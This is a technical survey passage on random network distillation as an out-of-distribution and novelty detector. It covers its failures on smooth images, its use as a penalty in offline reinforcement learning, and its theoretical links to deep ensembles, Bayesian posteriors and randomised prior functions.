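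A game score is only indirect evidence about OOD detection, because it also depends on how the agent learns from the bonus. The agents' behaviour also hints at what the error measures. Once they had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are difficult to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, the error stays high on rare inputs as well as on entirely new ones.

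### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

RND can detect novelty only if the predictor fails to match the target on unfamiliar inputs. Some setting of the predictor's weights reproduces the target exactly, and a predictor that reached it would have zero error on every input. Burda and colleagues argue from their MNIST test that standard gradient-based training does not overgeneralise in this way.

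The test is too small to settle the question, because it used simple images and showed only that more examples of a digit lower the error on that digit. RND can also fail when the predictor doesn't copy the target perfectly. It fails if the predictor extrapolates to some unfamiliar inputs as accurately as it fits the familiar ones, which is easier if the target is smooth. Teney and colleagues found that untrained ReLU networks almost always compute smooth functions.

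Jeong and colleagues show such a failure in two dimensions. They trained RND on points around a circle and computed the error over the whole plane. The error was high in some places outside the circle, but in the empty middle it was about as low as on the training points.

Part of this may follow from the scaling rule that also affects displacement. In ReLU networks without biases, both outputs grow in proportion to the input, so for any positive number $c$

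$$E(cx) = c^2 E(x).$$

The error is exactly zero when every input value is zero, even if the training data contain nothing similar. Unlike displacement, distillation error is correctly high for extreme inputs, but it can be too low for unfamiliar faint ones. This no longer holds exactly when the networks have biases, though the standard initialisation from He and colleagues sets biases to zero, and the target's stay at zero because it is never trained.

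Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, report two related problems with RND in games: the bonus fades as the predictor adapts, and the method needs a well-initialised target. They collected 2,700 screens from a skilled agent playing Montezuma's Revenge and trained RND on the earlier ones. Its error fell towards zero even on later screens that it had not yet been trained on. The target's features separated the rooms of the game well but hardly varied within a room, so RND could detect only large changes.

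A shrinking error harms an exploring agent, which needs a bonus large enough to influence its behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily harm an OOD detector, because AUROC depends only on how the errors rank. If the error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 on familiar inputs and from 0.1 to 0.001 on unfamiliar ones, the ranking stays the same. The lack of variation within a room is more serious for detection, because an unfamiliar input will get nearly the same error as a familiar one if the target network's outputs for the two barely differ.

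Burda and colleagues initialised the target with orthogonal weights, which may spread its outputs more evenly than independent random draws would. Pecháč and colleagues trained RND's target instead of comparing different random initialisations. They used self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, to give different screens different features. The best of their three versions raised the average number of rewards per game from 5.3 to 8.9 on Montezuma's Revenge and from 0.03 to 9.8 on Jumper, a platform game. It made almost no difference on Venture. A better target can therefore help, but training it gives up the simplicity of comparing a network with an untrained one.

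### Simple images look familiar

Choi and Chung (2019) ran the clearest test of RND as an image OOD detector in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*. Their target was the first 33 layers of ResNet-34, a standard image network, with random weights. The predictor had the same design plus two extra blocks of layers. They trained it without labels on 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives AUROC for plain RND and for their own variant, SVD-RND. LSUN contains images of scenes, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

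| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | RND | SVD-RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 21.1% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN house numbers | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 18.4% | 96.9% |
| LSUN | SVHN house numbers | 19.0% | 98.6% |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 43.0% | 79.5% |
| CelebA | SVHN house numbers | 41.0% | 99.9% |
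| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 96.3% |

Plain RND usually gave house numbers a lower error than the images it had trained on, whichever collection those came from. When the predictor had trained on CIFAR-10, a Tiny ImageNet picture usually had a higher error than a CIFAR-10 picture, as it should. But the Tiny ImageNet picture also had the higher error 82% of the time when the predictor had trained on Tiny ImageNet. The error therefore depended more on the kind of picture than on whether the predictor had trained on it, so the AUROC of 92.3% is weak evidence that RND can recognise its training data.

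Choi and Chung found that RND scores an image as more familiar after it is blurred. They blurred images using singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel as a sum of up to 32 simple patterns, and dropped the weakest patterns to remove fine detail. On average, RND's error was 8% lower on blurred CIFAR-10 images than on the originals, even though RND was trained only on sharp images. Adding random noise with a fifth of the image's strength raised the error by at least 14%.

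A likely explanation is that the predictor learns the target's response to coarse shapes, which many photographs share, better than its response to fine detail. The detail in a sharp photograph therefore adds to its error, while a blurred photograph or a plain house number has little detail. Low contrast may also lower the error, since halving all the input values of a network without biases divides its error by four. A detector built on a generative model, which learns to produce images like the training data, also failed, with an AUROC of 23.0% when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and SVHN the unfamiliar data.

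### Training against blurred images

SVD-RND makes blurred images part of the training. It has two fixed random targets, $g_0$ and $g_1$, and trains one predictor to match $g_0$ on each original image $x$ and $g_1$ on its blurred copy $\tilde{x}$, by minimising

$$\sum_x \lVert u(x) - g_0(x) \rVert^2 + \sum_x \lVert u(\tilde{x}) - g_1(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 .$$

The novelty score is $\lVert u(x) - g_0(x) \rVert^2$. On a smooth image, the predictor's output now tends to be close to $g_1$, which is far from $g_0$, so the score is high. For Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, Choi and Chung used two degrees of blur, each with its own target.

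The large gains in the table partly reflect tuning, because Choi and Chung chose the amount of blur using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. They also tested using several evenly spaced degrees of blur, which requires no unfamiliar images. With four degrees of blur and CIFAR-10 as familiar data, AUROC was 96.4% on SVHN and 98.8% on Tiny ImageNet. With Tiny ImageNet as familiar data, it was 93.9% on CIFAR-10, but only 83.1% with three degrees of blur instead of four. Most of the improvement therefore remains without tuning on unfamiliar data, though the method still depends on correctly guessing that unfamiliar images will be smoother than familiar ones. Other guesses can work better for other data, as with CelebA, where adding rotated photographs to the blurred ones raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 99.6%.

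Choi and Chung also tested how much the predictors had learned about the content of the images. They froze the first 27 layers of each predictor and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise the ten types of object in CIFAR-10. The classifier labelled 38% of images correctly with RND's predictor, 53% with SVD-RND's and 24% with random weights. When they added seven trainable layers instead of one, accuracy was 57% with RND's features and 66% with random ones. Training a predictor to imitate a random network evidently does little to teach it what the pictures show.

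One way around this is to apply RND to features that summarise the input. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does this to detect situations that a robot was not trained for. The four-layer target and six-layer predictor both receive an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the robot's observation. If the embedding leaves out irrelevant detail, the smoothness of the image should matter less, but RND can't detect novelty in anything the embedding omits.

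### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same error as a penalty. The agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out, for example because that would be dangerous. Its critic network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. These estimates can be far too high for actions missing from the record, and the actor, the network that chooses actions, then learns to prefer those actions. Subtracting a novelty score from the estimates should prevent this.

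An earlier study concluded that RND could not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) repeated that study's main experiment with records of a simulated walking robot, comparing the error on recorded actions with the error on random actions and on recorded actions with added noise. RND separated the recorded actions from the others about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics did. In the earlier study's code, the predictor had two fewer layers than the target, which may have left it unable to fit the target even on familiar data. Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm this because the earlier study did not publish its final settings.

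Yet an agent trained with the RND penalty still performed poorly. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the critic and trained the actor mainly to minimise the penalty. The actor should have learned to copy the recorded actions, which have the lowest penalty. Instead, its actions still had a much higher penalty than the recorded ones, and sometimes moved further away from them.

The cause was the way the target combined its two inputs, the robot's state and the action. Simply joining them into one list gave an error whose slope pointed towards the recorded actions only when the actor was already close to them. Nikulin and colleagues replaced this with feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which the state determines how much to stretch and shift the target's hidden features $h$ of the action:

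$$h \mapsto \gamma(s) \odot h + \beta(s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. In a small example with four states, the slope then pointed towards the recorded actions from everywhere. The resulting method, SAC-RND, had an average score of 85.2 on 18 datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly the level of an expert. An ensemble method with up to 50 critics also scored 85.2, and the best of the compared methods without ensembles scored 73.6. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, SAC-RND scored 76.6 and the best ensemble 83.6.

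So a score can rank inputs well and still be hard for an agent to minimise. An OOD detector needs only the ranking, so the positive result about separating actions is more relevant here, although it covers artificial changes to actions rather than natural unfamiliar data.

The experiments also conflict on how large the predictor should be. Nikulin and colleagues kept it as large as the target, because a larger predictor sometimes generalised to unfamiliar inputs. Pecháč and colleagues got their best results on Montezuma's Revenge with a predictor that had more layers than the target. The right size may depend on the type of input, since Nikulin and colleagues used short lists of measurements and Pecháč and colleagues used images.

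### Choosing a target that is harder to extrapolate

Jeong and colleagues explain overgeneralisation with the theory of very wide networks. In their simplified model, which leaves out the predictor's own random starting output, the predictor's output on $x$ is a weighted sum of the target's outputs on the training inputs. The weights $a(x)$ come from the predictor's neural tangent kernel, as in the formula for displacement. Write $k(x,x')$ for the covariance of the target's outputs on two inputs, which measures how far one output can be inferred from the other. As the number of outputs grows, the error approaches

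$$E(x) = k(x,x) - 2\,a(x)\,k(X,x) + a(x)\,k(X,X)\,a(x)^{\top}.$$

With one training input and a target whose outputs have variance 1, this is $1 - 2as + a^2$, where $a$ is the predictor's weight and $s$ is the covariance between the target's outputs on the training input and on $x$. If both are 0.9, the error is 0.19, so the new input looks fairly familiar. If the predictor still has a weight of 0.9 but the target varies so quickly that $s$ is only 0.1, the error is 1.63. RND therefore fails to detect unfamiliar inputs when the predictor's extrapolation matches the target's output. Giving both networks the same design makes this more likely.

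The remedy is to replace the target with random waves. Each output is $\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega \cdot x + b)$, where $\omega$ sets a random direction and frequency and $b$ is a random shift. The bandwidth, $\alpha$, controls how quickly the waves vary. The covariance between outputs on two inputs a distance $r$ apart is $e^{-r^2/(2\alpha^2)}$. At a distance of 1, it is 0.61 for a bandwidth of 1 and 0.0003 for a bandwidth of 0.25. In a two-dimensional test, the measured errors correlated at about 0.97 with the formula when the target had 64 outputs.

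On the walking and hopping tasks, the new target had an average score of 87.8, compared with 82.5 for SAC-RND. On AntMaze, the scores were 76.6 and 61.0. But Jeong and colleagues took the SAC-RND scores from later papers. Nikulin and colleagues' own scores for SAC-RND were higher, at 85.2 on the walking and hopping tasks and 76.6 on AntMaze. Compared with those, the new target gains 2.6 points on walking and hopping and nothing on AntMaze. Differences in tuning, random seeds or dataset versions could explain why the SAC-RND scores differ.

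The same caution applies to *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024), which uses several random targets instead of one. On records of a hopping robot acting at random, the paper lists a score of 32.7 for its own method and 19.6 for SAC-RND, but Nikulin and colleagues had reported 31.3 for SAC-RND. In Jeong and colleagues' comparison, the 2024 paper's method averaged 85.9 over all 18 datasets.

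Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, address a different weakness. When they trained RND on a small set of game states, states that it had seen equally often received very different bonuses. In their method, the target's output on a state $s$ is a fixed mean $\mu(s)$ plus fresh random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ at every visit. After $n$ visits, the best prediction is the average of $n$ noisy values, and its expected squared distance from the mean is

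$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(u(s) - \mu(s)\bigr)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With a variance of 1, the bonus is about 0.25 after four visits and 0.01 after a hundred, following the $1/n$ rule for counting visits. The bonus follows this rule exactly only if the predictor learns each state separately, which a real network does not do.

On Montezuma's Revenge, Fang and colleagues report 8,239 points for their method and 5,494 for RND. Burda and colleagues' original RND agents scored 8,152, so the new method's advantage depends heavily on how well the RND baseline was trained. The new method also relies less on a random network, since it worked best with the target's mean output set to 1 and the noise supplying the signal. Burda and colleagues had already mentioned earlier work in which a predictor trained to output zero everywhere gave a useful bonus, because its own random initialisation produces the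 error on unfamiliar inputs.

None of these newer targets has a reported AUROC on the image datasets where plain RND failed. A rapidly varying target should raise the error on smooth unfamiliar images, but it also makes RND more sensitive to irrelevant noise. Jeong and colleagues calculate this effect for a state observed twice with different noise. If the noise affects ten input values with a standard deviation of half the bandwidth, the average covariance between the target's outputs on the two observations falls from 1 to 0.13. A wider bandwidth would reduce this effect but also make the target less sensitive to real differences between states. Jeong and colleagues suggest using separate bandwidths for relevant and irrelevant variation, which requires knowing in advance which variation is relevant.

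## How the distillation error relates to ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Burda and colleagues supported the distillation error with arguments and experiments, but did not establish exactly what it measures. Deep ensembles and Bayesian inference give measures of uncertainty with a clearer meaning. A deep ensemble is several networks trained from different random weights, and their disagreement is treated as uncertainty. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over possible functions, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior, whose spread is the remaining uncertainty. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training, and exact Bayesian inference is rarely feasible for large networks. In 2026, Zanger and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks the distillation error matches an ensemble's disagreement, and that with a specially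 built target it matches the spread of a Bayesian posterior.

### Gaussian processes

The proofs use Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. It has a mean, often zero, and a covariance $k(x,x')$, which describes how closely the values at two inputs vary together. For example, if $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the value at every input has a variance of 1 before we see any data. Once we observe the value at $x=0$, the variance falls to $1-k(x,0)^2$, which is 0 at $x=0$, 0.63 at $x=1$ and 0.9999 at $x=3$. In general, exact observations at inputs $X$ leave a posterior variance of

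$$k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x).$$

The outputs of an infinitely wide untrained network form a Gaussian process because each output is the sum of many small random contributions. They remain normally distributed after training on squared error because each trained output is a weighted sum of initial outputs plus a fixed amount that comes from the labels.

### The error that remains after training

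The wide-network formula for displacement, with the neural tangent kernel $K$, also applies to distillation. The predictor $u$ trains on the target's outputs $g(X)$, so it ends at

$$u_T(x) = u_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(g(X)-u_0(X)\bigr).$$

Write $e_0 = u_0 - g$ for the difference between predictor and target before training. Subtracting $g(x)$ from both sides gives the difference after training:

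$$e(x) = e_0(x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}e_0(X).$$

The distillation error is the average of $e(x)^2$ over the outputs. The last term is the part of the initial difference that training removes. Training removes all of the difference on a training input, but almost none of it on an input with kernel values near zero.

Suppose the kernel is $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the only training point is at $x=0$, and the initial differences are 0.5 at $x=0$ and −0.6 at $x=3$. The kernel value between the two inputs is 0.011. After training, the difference is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ at the training point and $-0.6 - 0.011 \times 0.5 \approx -0.61$ at $x=3$.

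The error at $x=3$ is large only because the two networks happened to start far apart there. If the initial difference had been 0.01, the final difference would be about 0.004, and the unfamiliar input would look almost as familiar as the training point. Small initial differences are not especially rare. If the untrained outputs of both networks have a standard deviation of 1, they start within 0.1 of each other about 6% of the time.

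The remedy is to give both networks many outputs and average the squared errors. In the infinite-width limit the outputs are independent, so the average squared error over $m$ outputs has a relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of $\sqrt{2/m}$. The spread is 141% for one output, 45% for ten and about 6% for 512.

The earlier example with ten classes of photographs shows how the number of outputs affects detection. If the covariances of the untrained outputs equal the kernel values in that example, the expected squared error after training is 0.22 on a new frog and 1.08 on an apple. The apple gets the higher error 73% of the time with one output and 99% of the time with ten.

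### Why the error matches an ensemble's disagreement

Suppose $f_a$ and $f_b$ are two members of an ensemble that learned the same labels from different random weights. The labels add the same amount to both outputs, so they cancel when we subtract one output from the other:

$$f_a(x) - f_b(x) = d_0(x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}d_0(X),$$

where $d_0$ is the difference between the two members before training. This is the formula for the distillation error, with $d_0$ in place of $e_0$. Both $d_0$ and $e_0$ are differences between two independent random networks, so if all the networks have the same design, the two formulas give results with the same distribution. It makes no difference that both ensemble members train while only one of the distillation networks does.

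The average squared gap between two independent draws is twice their variance, so the ensemble's variance corresponds to half the distillation error. More precisely, Zanger and colleagues prove that half the mean squared error over $m$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $m+1$ independently trained networks. The extra network is needed because a sample variance measures distances from the sample's own average, which uses up one degree of freedom. One corollary in the paper leaves out the half, although its proof sketch divides by two. The factor does not affect AUROC, but reading the raw error as a variance gives a figure twice as large as the ensemble's.

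In theory, one predictor with 512 outputs can thus replace an ensemble of 513 networks. The two methods' results for a given input would still typically differ by about 9%, because each is a separate random estimate of the same variance, with a spread of about 6%.

The theorem assumes squared-error loss, very small training steps on the whole dataset, and fixed training inputs. An exploring agent violates the last assumption because it keeps collecting new data. The match with an ensemble also requires the predictor and target to have the same architecture, but Choi and Chung gave their predictor extra layers.

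Since the labels cancel, the ensemble's variance in this limit depends only on the training inputs. Randomly relabelling half the frogs as trucks would not change the variance on a new frog. The equivalence therefore concerns uncertainty from a lack of similar training inputs, and neither score would reflect unreliable labels.

### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, regard them as an approximation to Bayesian inference, and *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) links them to empirical Bayes, in which the data help to choose the prior. But according to *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), the predictions of an ordinary ensemble trained on squared error do not follow a Gaussian-process posterior,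 even when the networks are infinitely wide.

The ensemble's variance can differ from a Bayesian posterior variance because it depends on two different kernels. The covariance $k$ describes how the untrained outputs vary, while the neural tangent kernel $K$ determines how correcting the output on one input changes the outputs on others. A Bayesian posterior uses one kernel for both. Suppose there is one training input, all untrained outputs have a variance of 1, and the outputs on the training input and on $x$ have a covariance of 0.6. If training changes the output on $x$ by 90% of the correction on the training input, the ensemble's variance at $x$ is $1 - 2(0.9)(0.6) + 0.9^2 = 0.73$, whereas the posterior variance under the prior $k$ is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$.

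The 2020 paper solves this by adding a random, untrainable function to each ensemble member. Zanger and colleagues adapt the idea to distillation by changing the target. A network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden features, so the last layer's contribution to $K$ is exactly $k$. The missing part, $K-k$, comes from the earlier layers. They therefore use the target

$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla_\theta u_0(x)\cdot\psi,$$

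where $\psi$ contains an independent random number for each weight and bias in the predictor's earlier layers, and zeros for the last layer. The target's output is the rate at which the untrained predictor's output would change if its earlier weights moved in the direction $\psi$.

This target has covariance $K-k$ and is independent of the predictor's initial output, which has covariance $k$. Their difference before training therefore has covariance $K$, and after training its variance is

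$$K(x,x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior covariance $K$. Here the expected squared error equals the variance, without the factor of one half.

Adding one output's signed error to the posterior's mean prediction gives a random sample from the posterior. For example, if the mean prediction is 7.0 and two outputs have errors of 0.4 and −1.1, the samples are 7.4 and 5.9. A model with 512 outputs gives up to 512 independent samples, but a separate model has to estimate the mean.

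### One small experiment

Zanger and colleagues tested both equivalences on an artificial regression problem with ten training points and 5,000 test points. Each point consisted of three numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. They trained 512 separate two-layer networks and compared the variance of their predictions at each test point with the error of a single distillation model with 512 outputs. As the networks became wider, the average squared difference between the two measures fell sharply, and the measures correlated more closely and agreed better in scale. The Bayesian version showed the same trend.

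The result suggests that the theorems can be good approximations at practical widths, but it provides very little evidence about OOD detection. The test points came from the same distribution as the training points, so there were no OOD inputs with which to compute an AUROC. Small networks trained on ten points also fit the theory's assumptions much better than an image classifier does.

### Does a Bayesian interpretation make detection reliable?

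A score that matches a Bayesian posterior can still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the posterior depends on the prior. For example, the prior covariance $K(x,x') = xx'$ allows only straight lines through the origin. A single exact observation at $x=1$ determines the whole line, so the posterior variance is zero everywhere, even at $x=1{,}000$. The Bayesian distillation error would correctly match this variance and be zero there too, so it couldn't detect distant inputs.

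A related guarantee has the same limit. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020) shows that uncertainty estimates from random target networks never underestimate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian method, and that they converge to zero as data accumulate. The first result holds because, if we draw a target function from the prior, no predictor can have a lower average squared error than the posterior mean, whose average squared error is the posterior variance. In the example with one training input, a predictor that starts at zero has an average squared error of 0.73, which is above the posterior variance of 0.64.

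This argument applies to the average over random targets, so an individual target with few outputs can still give a small error by chance. Even the average error can be small far from the data if the prior implies certainty there. This may have happened in the empty middle of Jeong and colleagues' circle. If random networks are so smooth that their values on the circle nearly determine their value in the middle, the Bayesian uncertainty is small there too, and the guarantee holds even though the detector has missed an unfamiliar region.

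### Randomised prior functions

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) also combines trained networks with frozen random ones to measure uncertainty. The paper focuses on agents that have never received a reward. An ensemble trained only on zero rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere, which leaves no disagreement to guide exploration.

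In their method, each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network $f$ and its own frozen random network $p$. Training adjusts $f$ until $f+p$ fits the data. The members then agree on the training inputs, but elsewhere they can disagree because their frozen networks differ.

For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this method produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. It requires adding random noise to the labels and penalising large trainable weights. Suppose a model has one weight, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and we observe $y=1$ at $x=1$ with a noise variance of 1. The posterior for the weight has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The method draws a frozen weight $p$ from the prior and a noisy label $\tilde y$ with mean 1 and variance 1, then chooses the trainable weight $v$ to minimise

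$$(\tilde y - p - v)^2 + v^2.$$

The solution is $v = (\tilde y - p)/2$, so the model's total weight is $p + v = (\tilde y + p)/2$. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$, as required. The prior function's frozen weight $p$ contributes half of this variance. Without it, the total weight would be $\tilde y/2$, which has the right mean but a variance of only 0.25.

RND is closely related to a special case of this method. If all the labels are zero and there is no added noise or weight penalty, the trainable network must learn $-p$ on the training inputs. The sum $f+p$ is then the difference between a predictor $f$ and a fixed random target $-p$, and its square is a distillation error. The main practical difference is that Osband and colleagues' networks also learn the agent's real task, so the task can affect which inputs they represent similarly.

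An ordinary network's initial weights determine both its outputs before training and how it learns. Osband and colleagues suggest that a frozen network helps by separating these two roles. The frozen network also preserves the random function throughout training, whereas an ordinary network can overwrite its initial outputs as it learns.

### Where an ensemble's disagreement comes from

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how differences in the members' initial outputs and kernels contribute to an ensemble's disagreement. At finite width, the members have different kernels, so training spreads corrections across inputs differently in each. In the infinite-width limit, all members have the same kernel, so their disagreement comes only from the differences in their initial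 outputs.

For networks trained close to the theory's assumptions, the variance that involves kernel differences is inversely proportional to the network's width. In a two-dimensional example with 300 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 units, the variance from initial outputs alone reached about 0.11 and depended on an input's distance from the training points. The variance from kernels alone reached about 0.03 and depended on the input's direction.

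Kobayashi and colleagues then removed each source of disagreement in turn. To remove the initial outputs, they subtracted each network's own initial output, which made its prediction $f_T(x) - f_0(x)$. The length of this difference is the displacement, but their detector used how much the members disagreed about the difference. To remove the kernel differences, they gave all members the same initial weights, subtracted the initial output these weights produce, and added a different frozen random network to each member. This second version resembles an ensemble with randomised prior functions.

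The table gives AUROC for the ensemble's variance. The fully connected and small convolutional ensembles had five members, and the Wide ResNet ensembles, which used a much larger image network, had eight.

| Network and familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Ordinary ensemble | Initial outputs removed | Kernel differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | Clothing | 97.4% | 92.4% | 98.8% |
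| Fully connected, MNIST digits | Letters | 93.0% | 87.3% | 94.3% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 55.7% | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 88.4% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | SVHN house numbers | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | LSUN scenes | 89.1% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, squared error | SVHN house numbers | 86.3% | 88.0% | 84.1% |
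| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, squared error | LSUN scenes | 82.3% | 82.9% | 78.4% |

In the smaller networks, the initial outputs usually helped. Removing them lowered detection scores by five to six points on the digits and nine on LSUN. In the Wide ResNet, removing them had little effect, and with squared error it slightly improved detection. Kobayashi and colleagues describe this gain as significant, but they used a lenient threshold of $p<0.2$, and with cross-entropy every change was half a point or less.

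RND's equivalence with ensembles relies entirely on the initial outputs. If removing these outputs from an ensemble of large image classifiers hardly changes detection, most of the ensemble's useful disagreement must come from elsewhere, such as differences in what the members learn or in the random order of their training data.

### What breaks in finite networks that learn features

The version with kernel differences removed is closest to the variance that the theory equates with the distillation error. For the small convolutional network, its AUROC was below chance on house numbers and much higher on LSUN. Choi and Chung's RND detector showed the same pattern more strongly, with AUROCs of 21.1% on house numbers and 94.1% on LSUN. The networks were different, so the resemblance is only suggestive, but it fits with both methods giving plain images low out-of-distribution scores.

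The Wide ResNet ensemble reached 90.0% on the house numbers, nearly 70 points higher than RND. Differences in design might explain some of the gap, but its size is a strong reason not to assume that RND can replace an ensemble of modern classifiers.

Feature learning is a likely cause of the differences between ensembles and RND in finite networks. In the infinite-width theory, it makes no difference whether a network is trained to classify images or to match random outputs. In a finite network, the task shapes the features. Ensemble members learn features that help them tell the ten classes apart, while an RND predictor learns features that help it match its target. The two can then differ in which inputs they treat as similar to the training data. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the equivalence holds under these conditions.

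Finite width also reduces the benefit of using many outputs, because the outputs share the same hidden layers. Adding outputs averages out the randomness of the last layer's weights, but not the randomness of the hidden features.

Stopping training early also makes the error depart from the formula, which assumes full training. In the ten-class example, the predictor learns what all the photographs share about 540 times faster than what distinguishes one frog from another. If training stops early, the predictor can therefore still have a noticeable error on its own training photographs, where the formula gives zero.

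Ensembles and RND can also differ when the networks fail to fit their training data. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2020) trained networks on 5,000 points from the curve $y = x + \sin 4x + \sin 13x$. An ensemble of networks with three hidden layers of 64 units fitted the curve, and its variance was large outside the training range, as it should be. Networks with a single hidden layer, of either 64 or 2,048 units, could not fit the whole curve. The variance of their ensembles, with or without randomised prior functions, did not reflect the resulting errors within the training range.

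Abbas and colleagues explain that ensemble members can agree on the best fit they can reach, even when it is wrong. This agreement is correct for OOD detection, because the inputs are familiar. RND would behave differently, because it compares the predictor with the target rather than with another imperfect predictor. If the predictor cannot fit the target on some familiar inputs, its error stays high there and the detector raises false alarms.

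## How well an untrained network detects unusual inputs alone

Part of a detector's AUROC may come from the network's design, the preprocessing or the formula for the score, none of which depends on training. Researchers measure that part with a random-weights control, in which they rerun the detector with random weights and change nothing else. If AUROC is 85% with trained weights and 70% with random ones, training adds 15 points, and the detector scores the other 20 points above chance (50%) without it.

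The control also shows whether an untrained network already responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If it does, subtracting its response from the trained network's can remove that useful difference.

### New classes and altered photographs

Yang and colleagues ran this control with ImageNet-OOD, a dataset they built to isolate semantic shift. Its 31,807 photographs cover 637 classes that are not among ImageNet's 1,000. The photographs come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's, so the two sets look alike and differ mainly in subject. For covariate shift, they used copies of ImageNet photographs with severe blur or severe noise, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's classes.

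The experiment tested seven common detectors on each of five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. The detectors appear to be maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and three others that use the features before the last layer (ViM, KNN and ReAct).

AUROC was close to 50% on the new classes. It was above 50% on blurred photographs, so the detectors usually rated them as more novel than ordinary ImageNet photographs. On noisy photographs and ImageNet-R images it tended to be below 50%, meaning the detectors usually rated them as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two other network designs, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, had the same problem with altered photographs, except when DenseNet was used with the ViM detector.

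Comparison with the untrained networks suggests that nearly all of a trained detector's success on new classes comes from training. A trained ResNet-50 with maximum softmax probability reaches 79.2% on ImageNet-OOD, about 29 points more than the untrained networks. On blurred photographs, some of a trained detector's success could come from the design of the network and the score rather than from training.

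### Should an untrained network score 50%?

Yang and colleagues argue that a detector applied to an untrained network should perform at chance. A random network has not learned from any distribution, so no input is in-distribution for it, and a well-behaved detector should not rate one set of images as more unusual than another. They treat any departure from 50% as a failed sanity check.

The argument is partly right. Maximum softmax probability and energy use only the network's outputs, so with random weights these scores don't depend on the training data. Swapping which of two sets of images counts as familiar therefore reverses every comparison, and the two AUROCs average exactly 50%. For example, an AUROC of 90% becomes 10% when the roles are reversed.

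A single result can differ from 50% without any error in the detector's arithmetic, because blurring changes the pixels and can therefore change a random network's output. Contrast is one likely explanation for the pattern, because the logits of a ReLU network without biases grow in proportion to its input. Blurring removes contrast in fine detail, which may shrink the logits and make the probabilities more even. Noise adds contrast and may have the opposite effect.

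The argument is weakest for detectors that store information about the training data. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean and covariance of the training features, which define what is familiar even if the network's weights are random. Suppose the brightness of daytime photographs ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and that of night photographs from 0.1 to 0.3. A detector that scores darker photographs as more novel has an AUROC of 100% if the familiar photographs are the daytime ones and 0% if they are the night ones. A detector that stores the average brightness of the familiar photographs and measures the distance from it detects the shift in both cases, with an AUROC of 100% and no trained network.

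Whether this counts as success depends on the detector's purpose. A detector meant to find new classes should not flag night photographs, so if the untrained control network flags them, it exposes a confounder. But a detector that needs no training may be good enough for noticing that a camera has gone out of focus.

### What random features respond to

*Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* gives the most direct evidence about what an untrained network picks up. It compares the features of generated and real images to judge image generators. In one test, the researchers looked up the real photographs whose features were nearest to those of a generated face. A trained classifier returned adults wearing caps, and a second trained network returned men in front of green foliage, as in the generated picture. Two random networks returned faces with similar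 colours and brightness but very different ages, genders and backgrounds.

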